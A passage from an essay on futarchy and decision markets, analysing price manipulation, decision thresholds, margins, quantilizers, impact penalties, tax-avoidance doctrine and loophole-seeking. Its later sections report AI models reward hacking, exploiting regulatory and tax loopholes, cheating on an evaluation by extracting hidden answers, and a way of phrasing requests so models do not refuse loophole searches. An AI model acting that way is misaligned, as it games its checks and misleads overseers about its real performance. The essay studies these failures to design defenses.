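With loss thresholds, the same incentive can lead traders to hide serious harm. Suppose a region is considering a plan to loosen discharge permits, and the river price if the plan passes is 99. A trader has seen a study showing that the plan would lower the river measure to 80. If she sells until the price reaches 80, the rule blocks the plan and the exchange refunds her trades. If she stops at 98.1, the plan passes and she earns more than $18 on every asset she sold. She therefore makes the most money by keeping the price just high enough for the plan to pass. A second trader who has read the study has the same reason to stop there. Someone who loves the river might reveal the study anyway, but the market wouldn't pay her for it.

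Refunds can also make it free to veto a good plan. A port owner who wants to stop the rail link could sell the care asset until its price shows a three-point loss. If the plan fails, he gets his money back. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this kind of manipulation as costless after the fact. He does take a risk beforehand, because other traders may buy from him until the price recovers, and he then loses money when the plan passes. But if the rule has ten thresholds, he can pick whichever of the ten markets has the fewest traders.

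Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make an honest report the single best one for every trader only if each option always has some chance of adoption. Suppose two traders disagree only about a policy that the region will certainly reject. No later outcome can show who was right, so no payment scheme can reward the better forecast. Chen and colleagues propose choosing partly at random and dividing each payoff by the probability of choosing the option that was adopted. If the region adopts 1% of blocked plans and multiplies payoffs on them by 100, the trader with the river study expects to earn as much as she would if adoption were certain.

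Their proof covers one report at a time, so a trader who plans to bet repeatedly may still gain by misleading others first. But the result doesn't depend on which decision rule the region uses. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the rule, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen.

Hanson's random rejections don't meet this condition, because a plan that fails still has no chance of adoption. The trader with the river study would still earn nothing by revealing it.

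Adopting blocked plans at random can cause harm and make the market more expensive to run. If each blocked plan had a 1% chance of adoption, a region that blocked 100 plans a year would adopt about one of them. A market operator that could normally lose at most $10,000 on a market could lose $1 million at that chance and $10 million at 0.1%, so reducing the number of harmful adoptions raises the operator's possible losses. The region should also keep policies with irreversible effects out of the lottery and accept that their prices will be less trustworthy. If courts review plans before trading, those that violate rights shouldn't reach the lottery.

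Another way to avoid random choices is to ask one expert for a recommendation. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that a decision maker can pay for an honest recommendation only if a convex function can represent her preferences. A weighted sum meets this condition. A threshold on average losses doesn't, as three plans show:

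- Plan X adds 10 points to income and costs the river three.
- Plan Y changes nothing.
- Plan Z has an even chance of turning out like X or like Y.

Plan Z lowers the river's score by 1.5 points on average, so it stays under a two-point threshold, and the region prefers it to X and Y. But the expert's pay depends on the outcome, and Z's outcome always looks like that of X or Y. His expected pay for recommending Z therefore can't exceed what he could earn from the better-paying of the two.

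In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert whose client always takes the option that looks best. The client can reward the expert for reporting honestly which option is best and how much total value to expect from it, but not for honesty about any other part of the outcome. For example, a bonus for accurate river forecasts would tempt the expert to recommend plans whose effect on the river is easy to predict. The payment schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares that pay a dollar for each unit of value the client obtains.

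Such schemes also generally can't let an expert profit when the project goes badly. This conflicts with the need to let skeptics sell assets they don't own, which helps them resist someone who is buying approval. Oesterheld and Conitzer require their schemes to work whatever the experts know, and a real market might do well enough without meeting that demanding standard. Still, a region that wants honest advice without a lottery has a reason to combine its values into one number.

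### Several rewards in AI training

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model on several rewards. Research on reinforcement learning with more than one objective dates back to at least 1998 and includes versions of all four rules.

An influential example of thresholds is the work of Dai and colleagues in 2023. As *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, they trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. The usual method maximizes

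helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit),

where the penalty λ rises whenever harm exceeds the limit, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested different penalties when choosing the best of several answers. Below a certain value of λ, the chosen answers broke the limit, and above it they lost helpfulness unnecessarily.

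A limit on average harm therefore works like a weight that the training process finds by trial and error. A region could copy this by raising the river's weight whenever losses exceed the budget. Looser discharge permits pass at a weight of 0.1 and fail above 0.15. But the region would have to damage its river to learn the right weight, whereas developers can discard a model that breaks its limit during training. A limit on average harm also allows a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones, so it is a poor model for protecting rights.

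Recent experiments show how weighted sums fail under strong optimization. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for correct answers and for short ones. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered only "1", though the correct answer is 4. Brevity is the easier reward to earn because a model can always give a short answer, even when it can't reason its way to the correct one. The paper proves, for a simplified model of training, that any rule that treats two such rewards alike eventually favors the easier one, wherever training starts. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Models trained with constraint-based methods also lost much of their accuracy.

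Their own method gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. One model trained this way solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when trained on the simple sum, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only to be correct. The method is close to a lexical order, and it works because correctness is pass or fail, so many answers tie on correctness and brevity can decide between them. A region can get the same benefit by first ruling out plans that don't keep the water safe to drink, then comparing incomes among the rest.

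Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replaced the average of several rewards with a "soft minimum" that gives low scores extra weight. For M scores Z, it equals

−(1/k) × ln[(1/M) × Σ exp(−kZ)],

where a larger k brings the result closer to the lowest score. Scores of 3 and −1 have the same average as two scores of 1. At k = 1, their soft minimum is about −0.3, against 1 for the balanced pair. In training on medical questions, with AI judges scoring each answer on several criteria, the largest model finished with an average test score of 0.217 using the soft minimum and 0.042 using a standard averaging method.

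Using only the lowest score worked less well, partly because it magnifies errors. When Montero and colleagues made one criterion's scores random, the strict minimum gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times for the soft minimum. This is the false-block problem again, because the lowest score will often come from the noisiest measure. In the medium-sized model, having the judge give one overall score worked about as well as the soft minimum (0.160 against 0.152).

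Searching for changes that improve every objective at once can also work better in training than the Pareto rule in government. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that weighted training can miss such changes and report better trade-offs from a method that looks for them. A model in training goes through many small adjustments, so it has many chances to find one that harms no objective, whereas a region considers far fewer policies, most of which hurt somebody.

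### The case for one metric

In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson argues that anyone who wants to act consistently must combine all values into a single measure of utility. He adds that every political system uses some measure to decide who wins, and that democracies use votes.

Two plans show what he means by consistency. The first raises income by 10 points and lowers the river's score by 2.1, so a two-point threshold blocks it. The second raises income by only 0.1 points and lowers the river's score by 1.9, so it passes. Five plans like the second would raise income by half a point and lower the river's score by 9.5. The region would end up with less income and a dirtier river than if it had adopted the first plan alone.

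No fixed weight on the river could produce that result, because any weight low enough to pass the second plan (below about 0.05) would also pass the first, which passes at any weight below about 4.8. A threshold in effect gives the river zero weight up to two points and unlimited weight after that. A cumulative budget would limit the combined effect of the five small plans, but one worthless plan could still use up nearly the whole allowance.

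This argument for weights is strong for ordinary trade-offs, such as commuting time against income, but weaker for losses that people refuse to accept in exchange for money, because a region can consistently apply the wrong weight. Explicit weights also require residents to agree on numbers. People who disagree about how much a clean river is worth may still agree that its water must be safe to drink.

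A region that keeps strict limits alongside a weighted metric should publish the weight that each blocked plan implies. If a limit on the river stops a plan that would have raised the income score by 10 points and lowered the river score by 2.1, the region has valued each river point at at least about 4.8 income points. Residents who think that value is far too high can ask for a looser limit, and those who think it is fair can ask why the metric gives the river a weight of only 0.1.

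## Limiting how hard the market optimizes

Rights, vetoes and extra measures protect only the values somebody has thought to name. A region can also weaken its overall search for higher incomes, which gives some protection to values nobody has named. It can favor existing law, require larger or longer-lasting price differences, charge for, ration or delay proposals, try them out first, or choose partly at random. Each option also blocks or slows some good policies.

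### The default and the margin

Futarchy keeps existing law unless prices clearly favor a change. Hanson points out that if nobody trades on a proposal, the worst result is a missed improvement. A market with only a few traders is more dangerous, because a stray price could get a bad policy approved. He therefore wants a cautious definition of "clearly". For example, the price difference might have to be at least twice both bid-ask spreads in each of two consecutive weeks.

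Suppose errors in the price difference follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With no margin, half of all useless proposals would pass. With a margin of 0.6 points, about 2% would pass a one-week test, and about one in 2,000 would pass two weekly tests if the errors were independent. In practice the errors would rarely be independent, because traders who misread a plan in the first week will probably still misread it in the second. The same rule would also reject many small improvements. School repairs that really add half a point would have a 37% chance of passing one weekly test and a 14% chance of passing two independent ones.

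MetaDAO's margin is larger. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, the average price assuming approval over the trading period must be at least 3% higher than the average price assuming rejection. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* uses the same figure in its example. Each organization on the platform can set its own margin.

The table applies different margins to the rail link (A), looser discharge permits (B), the housing closure (C), the protest ban (D) and the school repairs (E).

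| Margin | Approved | Income | River | Assembly | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | +12 | −20 | −30 | −3 |
| 1 point | A, B, C, D | +11.5 | −20 | −30 | −5 |
| 2.25 points | B, C, D | +9.5 | −20 | −30 | −5 |
| 3 points | B, C | +7 | −20 | 0 | −5 |
| 3.5 points | C | +4 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 4.5 points | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-point margin rejects the harmless school repairs and admits all three harmful proposals. Raising the margin to 2.25 points blocks only one more proposal, the rail link. The housing closure, whose entire gain comes from gaming the metric, is the last to be rejected as the margin rises. A margin removes small, noisy gains, but heavily gamed proposals clear it most easily, because real improvements take money and work and so are often small, while a trick can move the metric a long way.

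A wider margin makes it more expensive to buy approval. In the example of the consultant who wants $1 million from a DAO, each extra percentage point adds about $100,000 to her losses if other traders sell her 10 million tokens. A margin of 8% would eliminate her profit, but it would also block all five of the region's proposals.

To set the margin, a designer can open markets on dummy proposals that change nothing important, such as renumbering some forms, and mix them in with the real ones. If she wants no more than one in 100 useless proposals to pass, she can choose the margin that 99 of 100 dummies fail to reach. She would need another reason to set a wider margin.

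Hanson suggests combining small improvements. Together, repairs in four towns might add two points. Traders could also approve a general policy for deciding all such repairs by a narrower measure, as he suggests for stadiums. But a bundle can hide a harmful clause whose effect on income is too small to matter, so reviewers should require a separate price for any part that does something different from the rest.

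The strongest objection to the default is that it protects existing injustice, as the Pareto rule does. Repealing an existing protest ban would fail to clear the margin even if the ban did nothing for income. The region could make old laws expire unless traders approve them again, but traders would renew a ban that raises income. The exemption for policies that restore a protection works better here too. Courts or elected representatives would decide on those policies instead of the market. The default would then cover ordinary matters, where stability has some value because families and businesses have planned around the law.

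### Fees and caps

It is reasonable to set the fee for a proposal by the value of the time it takes from the people it might affect. If 500 people each spend four hours on a proposal, and their time is worth $50 an hour, it takes $100,000 worth of their time. This equals Hanson's sample fee, which is refunded tenfold on approval.

The refund affects which proposals are worth submitting more than the fee does. With a tenfold refund, a proposal needs a 10% chance of passing to break even before drafting costs, whether the fee is $100,000 or $1 million. Raising the fee mainly excludes people who can't afford it. Refunding only twice the fee would raise the break-even chance to 50%, which would discourage weak proposals but also the school repairs, which have a 14% chance of passing. It wouldn't discourage the housing closure, which is almost certain to pass, or factory owners with millions to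 gain from looser permits.

A region can treat honest failure more gently than abuse. ENS, a DAO on the Ethereum network, approved a rule proposed by steward.estmcmxci.eth that lets people submit proposals with less backing if they post a bond. Voters who oppose such a proposal can vote either "against" or "against with penalty", which puts the bond at risk. A decision market has no such vote, but its reviewers could keep the deposit of a proposer who hid something and return the deposit of one whose idea was merely unpopular.

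A cap on proposals limits how many harmful policies can pass in a year and gives reviewers time to read, but it also makes each submission slot valuable. *Practical Futarchy Setup* would auction the slots, and a participant in a discussion of it worries that the winners will fill them with safe proposals of little value. Hanson's reward encourages this because it doesn't grow with the size of a successful plan's benefit. A plan with a 98% chance of adding 0.7 points earns its proposer $980,000 on average, while one with a 50% chance of adding five points earns her $500,000, even though the second is worth over three times as much to the region.

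Paying proposers according to the metric would solve that problem by making them search harder for high incomes, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. The region could instead set the cap at the number of proposals reviewers can read properly, reserve some places for each policy area, and fill them by lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard.

### Price tests, delays and trials

Averaging the price over a longer period makes it harder to win with a last-minute purchase. Holding the price ten points too high for the final hour raises a three-day average by 0.14 points and a two-week average by 0.03. MetaDAO uses a three-day average by default, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*, and it also limits how quickly the price used in the average can move.

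But longer tests leave more time for news to arrive, which brings back the selection bias that Hanson wants to avoid with a short window. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns that a short window also has a danger, since it can make buying while the price is rising and selling at the margin more attractive to a trader than correcting the price. The region can reduce this conflict by publishing a proposal weeks before trading starts. Skeptics then have time to study a 300-page plan, and the market can stay open just long enough to smooth out a burst of trading.

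Delaying a policy after the market approves it gives people time to find harms that traders missed. Hanson's veto based on next year's definition of welfare creates no such delay, because a policy that survives it becomes law at once. A designer who wants a waiting period has to add one separately.

Delaying a good policy can kill people. If an ambulance plan would save 120 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 60 more deaths. If the delay has a 5% chance of exposing a fatal flaw in time, it saves lives on balance only if the flaw would have killed more than 1,200 people, which few ambulance plans could do. With looser discharge permits, a chance to save fish that might take years to return is worth six months of lost income. The length of the delay should therefore depend on how hard the harm would be to reverse and on what people lose by waiting. Urgent policies could take effect at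 once but expire after six months unless the region approves them again.

A trial goes further and puts a policy into force in one district or for a limited time. Hanson suggests that supporters of an unpopular idea could first persuade traders to allow it locally. A trial limits the damage and can show the policy's actual effects, but only those the region measures. If a policy closed low-rent housing in one district, that district's average income would rise, and the trial would look like a success. Trials also miss slow harms. A two-year trial of looser pollution permits could end before the fish stop breeding. Factories may also pollute less than usual during the trial because they hope for permanent approval. A trial needs to last long enough for the slowest harm that anyone seriously fears to appear, which makes some policies unsuitable for one.

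### Choosing at random from the best

The region can also stop short of choosing the plan with the highest forecast. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way for AI systems to do this, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. For a region, it would work like this:

1. Collect a large set of ordinary plans, meaning ones that people might well have chosen anyway.
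2. Rank them by their forecast effect on the metric.
3. Keep the best fraction, q.
4. Choose one of those at random.

With N equally likely plans, each has a 1/N chance of being an ordinary choice. After the ranking, each plan that remains has a chance of 1/(qN), and the rest have none. No plan's chance has grown by more than 1/q, so

expected hidden harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected hidden harm.

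At q = 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level.

Suppose the set holds 10,000 plans whose forecast gains follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of one point. One plan would do hidden damage worth 200 points of income, and the others would do none. In the worst case, the harmful plan has the highest forecast.

| Plans kept | Average forecast gain | Chance of the ruinous plan | Expected hidden harm |
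|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Best 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| Highest forecast only | 3.85 | Certain | 200 |

Choosing from the best 1% keeps about 70% of the gain from choosing the top plan and removes 99% of the expected harm. With these numbers, choosing from the best 10% does better still, leaving 1.55 points after subtracting the harm, compared with 0.67 for the best 1%. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

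Setting q this way requires an estimate of ordinary hidden harm, which the region lacks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a designer who keeps tightening the selection will seem to get better results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilizer could adjust its own cutoff.

The guarantee also requires counting hidden harms without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose 9,900 plans each have a hidden benefit of one point, and the 100 with the highest forecasts each have a hidden harm of 99. The average hidden effect is zero, so the set looks safe, but choosing from the top 1% always brings a hidden harm of 99 points. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden harm can't exceed a known, tolerable amount, the best guarantee comes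 from either choosing the highest forecast or copying ordinary choices. A region with firm limits on the worst losses therefore has less need for a lottery.

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, a program that learned to maximize how far a figure leaned forward made the figure fall over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the one game where the guarantee applied.

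Softer kinds of random choice, which pick high scorers more often than low ones, have had similar results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some soft settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for every type of error. Khalaf and colleagues note that a designer has to tune both the softness and the number of candidates, and they offer a close substitute with only one setting to tune. A commenter on a Forethought newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

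### What could count as ordinary in politics

*Embedded Agency* compares the ordinary set to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, from which a random pick is very likely safe. But the top 60% of the region's five proposals are the housing closure, the looser permits and the protest ban, so a random choice among them always does harm.

Submitted proposals generally make a poor ordinary set, because proposers have already searched for high scores. If each submission is the best of 1,000 drafts, choosing from the best 1% of submissions can multiply the harm of typical drafts by 100,000. Anyone with an AI system could also flood the set with versions of their own plan.

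Laws that comparable regions have adopted and kept for ten years are a better source, since people have had time to complain about them. But they include old injustices and help little with new problems. The region could add plans from officials and randomly chosen residents who write without seeing any forecasts. It would then have to remove plans that violate rights, because a limit of 100 times the ordinary harm is worthless if ordinary harm is high.

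Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harm occurs only if the region adopts three particular policies in a row. If each choice can be up to 100 times as likely as usual, the harm can be up to a million times as likely. Choosing a full year's program at once, instead of one policy at a time, would reduce this problem, but a large set of complete programs is harder to collect.

A lottery is easiest to defend when the plans have similar forecasts, and hardest when lives depend on the difference. People whose plan loses the draw may reasonably ask why the region chose one with a lower forecast. If the forecasts were 2.9 and 2.8 points, the region can answer that pricing errors alone could explain the gap. The choice is much harder to justify if a hospital plan that would save 100 lives loses to one that would save 60, because the region gives up 40 lives to protect against a harm that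 nobody can describe. The region should also commit in advance to a single draw, since an official who can redraw ten times and keep the result she likes can multiply the possible harm by ten.

### Impact penalties

An *impact penalty* subtracts points for how much a policy changes the world, whatever the change is. The region would approve a policy only if

metric gain − λ × size of the change > 0,

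where a larger λ makes it more cautious. The difficulty is measuring the size of the change. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. A region could similarly ask how much a policy would alter what later governments could do. Killing the river's fish would score badly because no later government could quickly bring back fishing, whereas the school repairs would close off very little.

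Unlike a margin, this penalty can distinguish a large gain with few side effects from a large gain with many. But it also penalizes large improvements, such as ending a disease, and because it measures change from the status quo, it protects existing injustice too. A proposer could avoid the penalty by splitting a large change into small ones, unless the region adds them up from a fixed starting point. The method has worked in small simulated worlds, including some based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. Neither Hanson's sample rules nor MetaDAO's settings include such a penalty. To use one, a region would first need a credible way to measure the options it wants to keep.

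## Proposals that obey every limit and still game the metric

A designer can test a set of limits by looking for harmful plans that they permit. She takes the part of a proposer who wants the highest score and doesn't care how residents fare. A good place to start is with plans similar to one the limits forbid, such as closing low-rent housing (proposal C).

### Forbidding the best option

A proposal can obey every limit and still game the metric because whatever made a forbidden option score well usually makes the closest permitted option score well too. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*.

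In his example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They penalize that, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it starts looking for a new one. They penalize drugging people at all, and it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans. In symbols, the designers respond to a bad optimum Xᵢ by subtracting a penalty Pᵢ from the score:

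Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

Everything seems fine until the AI gains a new capability. It then chooses the option that changes Xᵢ just enough to escape Pᵢ.

Yudkowsky expects proposals to obey every limit and still game the metric when the optimizer will take any route to its goal, there are too many routes to list, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, designers could forbid the center square and be sure that no other square serves the same purpose, but they can't be sure that no other policy serves the same purpose as one they forbid.

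The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that maximizing a score minus a list of ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so sensible developers would build something else. Futarchy's designer has less freedom to do so, because futarchy is itself a fixed metric with exceptions.

### Bus fares

Suppose the region forbids any policy that closes low-rent housing. A proposer submits a plan to double fares on the buses that poorer residents take to work. If 89% of the poorer tenth leave, average income rises from 100 to 103.5. Bus fares don't affect the river or the right to assemble. The frail tenants who would have lost their home helps if the housing had closed don't commute, so care doesn't change either. Limits and markets covering all four measures would show a 3.5-point gain in average income and no loss.

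The table continues the contest for two more rounds, with each new rule added to the earlier ones.

| Newest rule | Nearest permitted proposal | Share of the poorer tenth who leave | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Close low-rent housing | 100% | +4.0 |
| No closing low-rent housing | Double the bus fares | 89% | +3.5 |
| No raising fares on those routes | Keep the fares but start the buses at 10 a.m. | 77% | +3.0 |
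| No cutting transport to poorer districts | Pay poorer residents to move away | 65% | +2.5 |

Each patch takes half a point off the best remaining trick, but the patches also do damage. After the second, the region can't raise fares when fuel prices double, and after the third, it can't cancel a bus that nobody rides.

All four proposals work because the metric averages the incomes of whoever lives in the region when the bets pay out. The region could instead average the later incomes of everyone who lived there when trading opened, wherever they live by then. A poorer tenant, whose income is 64 on the region's scale, would still count as 64 after moving away, so closing the housing would no longer raise the metric. If moving costs each displaced tenant five points of income, the closure would lower the metric by 0.5 and the fare increase would lower it by about 0.4. The moving grants would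 raise it only if the people who took them went on to earn more, in which case those people would really be better off.

This change removes the motive for driving people out, whether by bus fares or by a method nobody has thought of yet. But if residents who die drop out of the average, the death of a poor resident raises it, so the region should count the dead as having an income of zero. Newcomers don't count at all, which creates a motive to take from them. Somebody also has to trace the people who leave.

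Changing the metric works here because the gain was never real. But the protest ban (proposal D) would make people richer by keeping freight moving, so a better measure of income would still favor it, along with a ruinous permit fee or a rule requiring every march to carry $10 million of insurance. If successive evasions exploit the same error in the metric, the designer should fix the metric instead of patching each evasion, but if the gain is real and the means are the problem, she needs a limit broad enough to cover means she hasn't listed.

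### Rules and standards in tax law

Tax authorities have long written such limits against clever, well-paid opponents. Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, which settles in advance what people may do, from a *standard*, which a judge applies to each case afterward, such as a ban on abusive arrangements.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is better value when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose a rule costs $200,000 to write and $1,000 to apply, and a standard costs $20,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. They cost the same at 20 cases, and the rule is cheaper after that. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

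Both advantages shrink when people are searching for gaps. A new trick may never come up 20 times in the same form, and a proposer who can easily find out what a rule covers can write a plan that falls just outside it.

British courts have read tax statutes in light of their purpose since a 1981 case called *Ramsay*. This approach has defeated many artificial schemes, but not all. Tax Journal's *When Ramsay does not rescue HMRC* describes three family trusts that used a partnership to hold an asset that had risen in value. One provision prevented a tax charge when the asset went into the partnership. Liquidating the partnership then stopped that provision from applying before the asset came out, so the earlier gain escaped tax. HMRC, the tax authority, invoked *Ramsay* without success.

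Since 2013 HMRC has also had a general anti-abuse rule, which is a standard despite its name. It lets HMRC cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. An independent panel gives its opinion first. The panel's first ruling, on companies that rewarded employees through trusts, favored HMRC, according to International Tax Review's *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling*.

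The American equivalent grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory had set up a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that what was really a dividend would be taxed as a capital gain. She had followed the wording of the law on corporate reorganizations, but the Supreme Court held that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant. Congress wrote the resulting *economic-substance doctrine* into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction.

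Judges can also read a standard narrowly. In 2026 the Court of Appeal decided a case about an Irish company that had bought a debt claim in the collapse of Lehman Brothers' British arm. A treaty exempted the interest from British tax, but an anti-abuse clause withdrew the exemption from anyone whose purpose was to take advantage of it. HMRC lost in all three courts that heard the case (Singh, 2026, *HMRC's appeal dismissed*). Lady Justice Falk emphasized that using an advantage the treaty expressly grants isn't automatically abuse, according to Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*.

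Nobody knows how much avoidance these standards prevent, because nobody counts the schemes that advisers abandon, but they clearly haven't ended it. Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* (2026), by a longstanding critic of the firm involved, describes a scheme sold to landlords. A tribunal ruled only that the firm had no duty to disclose the scheme and did not decide whether it saves tax, but the firm is using the ruling to start selling the scheme again. A region should expect that if it rules narrowly that a plan broke no limit, proposers will use the ruling to justify copying the plan.

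### Language models that find loopholes

Finding tax loopholes used to require expensive specialists. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They collected 36 known American schemes, gave models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a plan. A tax lawyer judged that OpenAI's o1-preview had produced a fully working plan in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. One of o1-preview's plans, which appears to be new, uses a shared fund to give the taxpayer most of the loss from a pair of offsetting bets, then lets other investors increase their stakes so they receive most of the gain.

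The models were worse at recognizing schemes that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work, but three newer reasoning models still rated between 12 and 20 of them as potentially viable.

Models can also exploit a loophole even when they correctly identify what the other person wants. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object, although it always answered correctly when asked whether the user wanted more than one. The results for ambiguously worded tax laws were weaker and harder to interpret, because many models judged that the government would prefer people to pay less. The models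 in both studies are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

The closest experiment to a decision market is by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes, and simulated the outcomes under the original wording. They trained a model to score well under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that the missing amendments had closed. One plan for airline tickets exploited nine of the ten loopholes. It included buying a cheaper ticket to a farther city, getting off at the connection, and taking only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would have gone on to the final stop.

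Liu and colleagues banned each loophole as the model found it. They continued this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, and new loopholes kept accumulating. Later plans often kept the old mechanism while sounding more compliant with the bans. The researchers conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward itself, which is consistent with what happened with the bus fares.

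These were simulations in which another AI model played the institution and judged the matches. The trained model may have read about the real loopholes before the experiment, but it also found 52% of the loopholes planted in 20 invented worlds. An untrained model that generated many answers found 61%, so a proposer may not need to train anything.

Loopholes also make it hard to tell how well an optimizer is doing. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than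 270 hours. METR regards none of these numbers as robust.

A region faces the same problem when it judges its own record. Its five original proposals raise average income by 12 points, or by 8 if the housing closure counts as gaming. The region should publish both figures.

### Comparing the defenses

A *purpose clause* states what a limit is for and forbids anything that defeats that purpose. The region could say that no policy may raise measured income mainly by changing whose income counts. This would cover every row of the bus-fare table, including plans nobody had foreseen. The clause could also block school repairs that attract richer families, so reviewers should ask for a separate forecast of present residents' incomes. If the repairs add 0.5 points and 0.4 points of that goes to present residents, the repairs should be allowed.

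Penalties on proposers work only if somebody notices the trick. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to make the "maximum profit legally" would find some hacks that people can't comprehend, and argues that sanctions will surely fail against these. When Liu and colleagues made the penalties in their simulations up to 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* notes that some penalties also require reviewers to judge whether a proposal's terms were abusive. Penalties frighten honest people too, since a proposer with a 5% chance of wrongly losing a $1.25 million deposit has an expected loss of $62,500. Forfeiture is better suited to punishing lies and concealment than to punishing lawful plans that a reviewer finds objectionable.

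The region could also pay people to report loopholes, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. But Hanson's sample rules pay $1 million to someone who uses the loophole, so a $50,000 reward for reporting it will mostly attract people who would have reported it anyway. A purpose clause makes reporting more attractive by comparison. If the fare plan has an even chance of being rejected under the clause, submitting it is worth $500,000 on average before the fee, the same as ten reports. Factory owners or landlords who profit from the policy itself will still submit it. The region should pay once for each mechanism, or one person could collect separately for bus fares, bus timetables and bus stops. Nobody who helped draft the limits should be eligible, since drafters could leave gaps and report them later.

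Adversarial review looks for loopholes before the limits take effect. It could work like this:

1. Give a team the exact wording of the metric and the limits, and ask for permitted plans that raise the metric as far as possible. AI models should get the same request in those neutral terms. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused to look for loopholes when asked directly but almost never refused to maximize a score.
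2. Rank the plans by forecast gain, and give the highest-scoring ones to the panel of residents that rates drafts.
3. For each plan that cheats, write down how it raises the metric. Fix the metric if the gain is false and the limits if the gain is real, then start again.
4. Check the finished limits against past policies again, since each fix can make them too broad.

People have to check the results, because models asked to criticize their own strategies flagged only 37% of the loopholes in Liu and colleagues' experiment. An expert needed at least nine hours to construct and verify each of the 36 tax schemes. At $1,000 an hour, nine hours would cost $9,000, which Hanson's $100,000 submission fee would easily cover. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes translating the law into a formal language that a planning program can search systematically, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt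 that this will scale, because translating even a few sections takes so much work.

A review that finds no further loopholes is weak evidence of safety. If the limits have ten loopholes and a review has an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it will miss about four on average and has less than a 1% chance of finding all ten.

Yudkowsky prefers listing what an optimizer may do to listing what it may not. A region could let the market decide only on named subjects, such as building repairs and transport. That would exclude the protest ban but not the bus fares, because setting fares is ordinary business that such a list would include.

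### How much discretion to give judges

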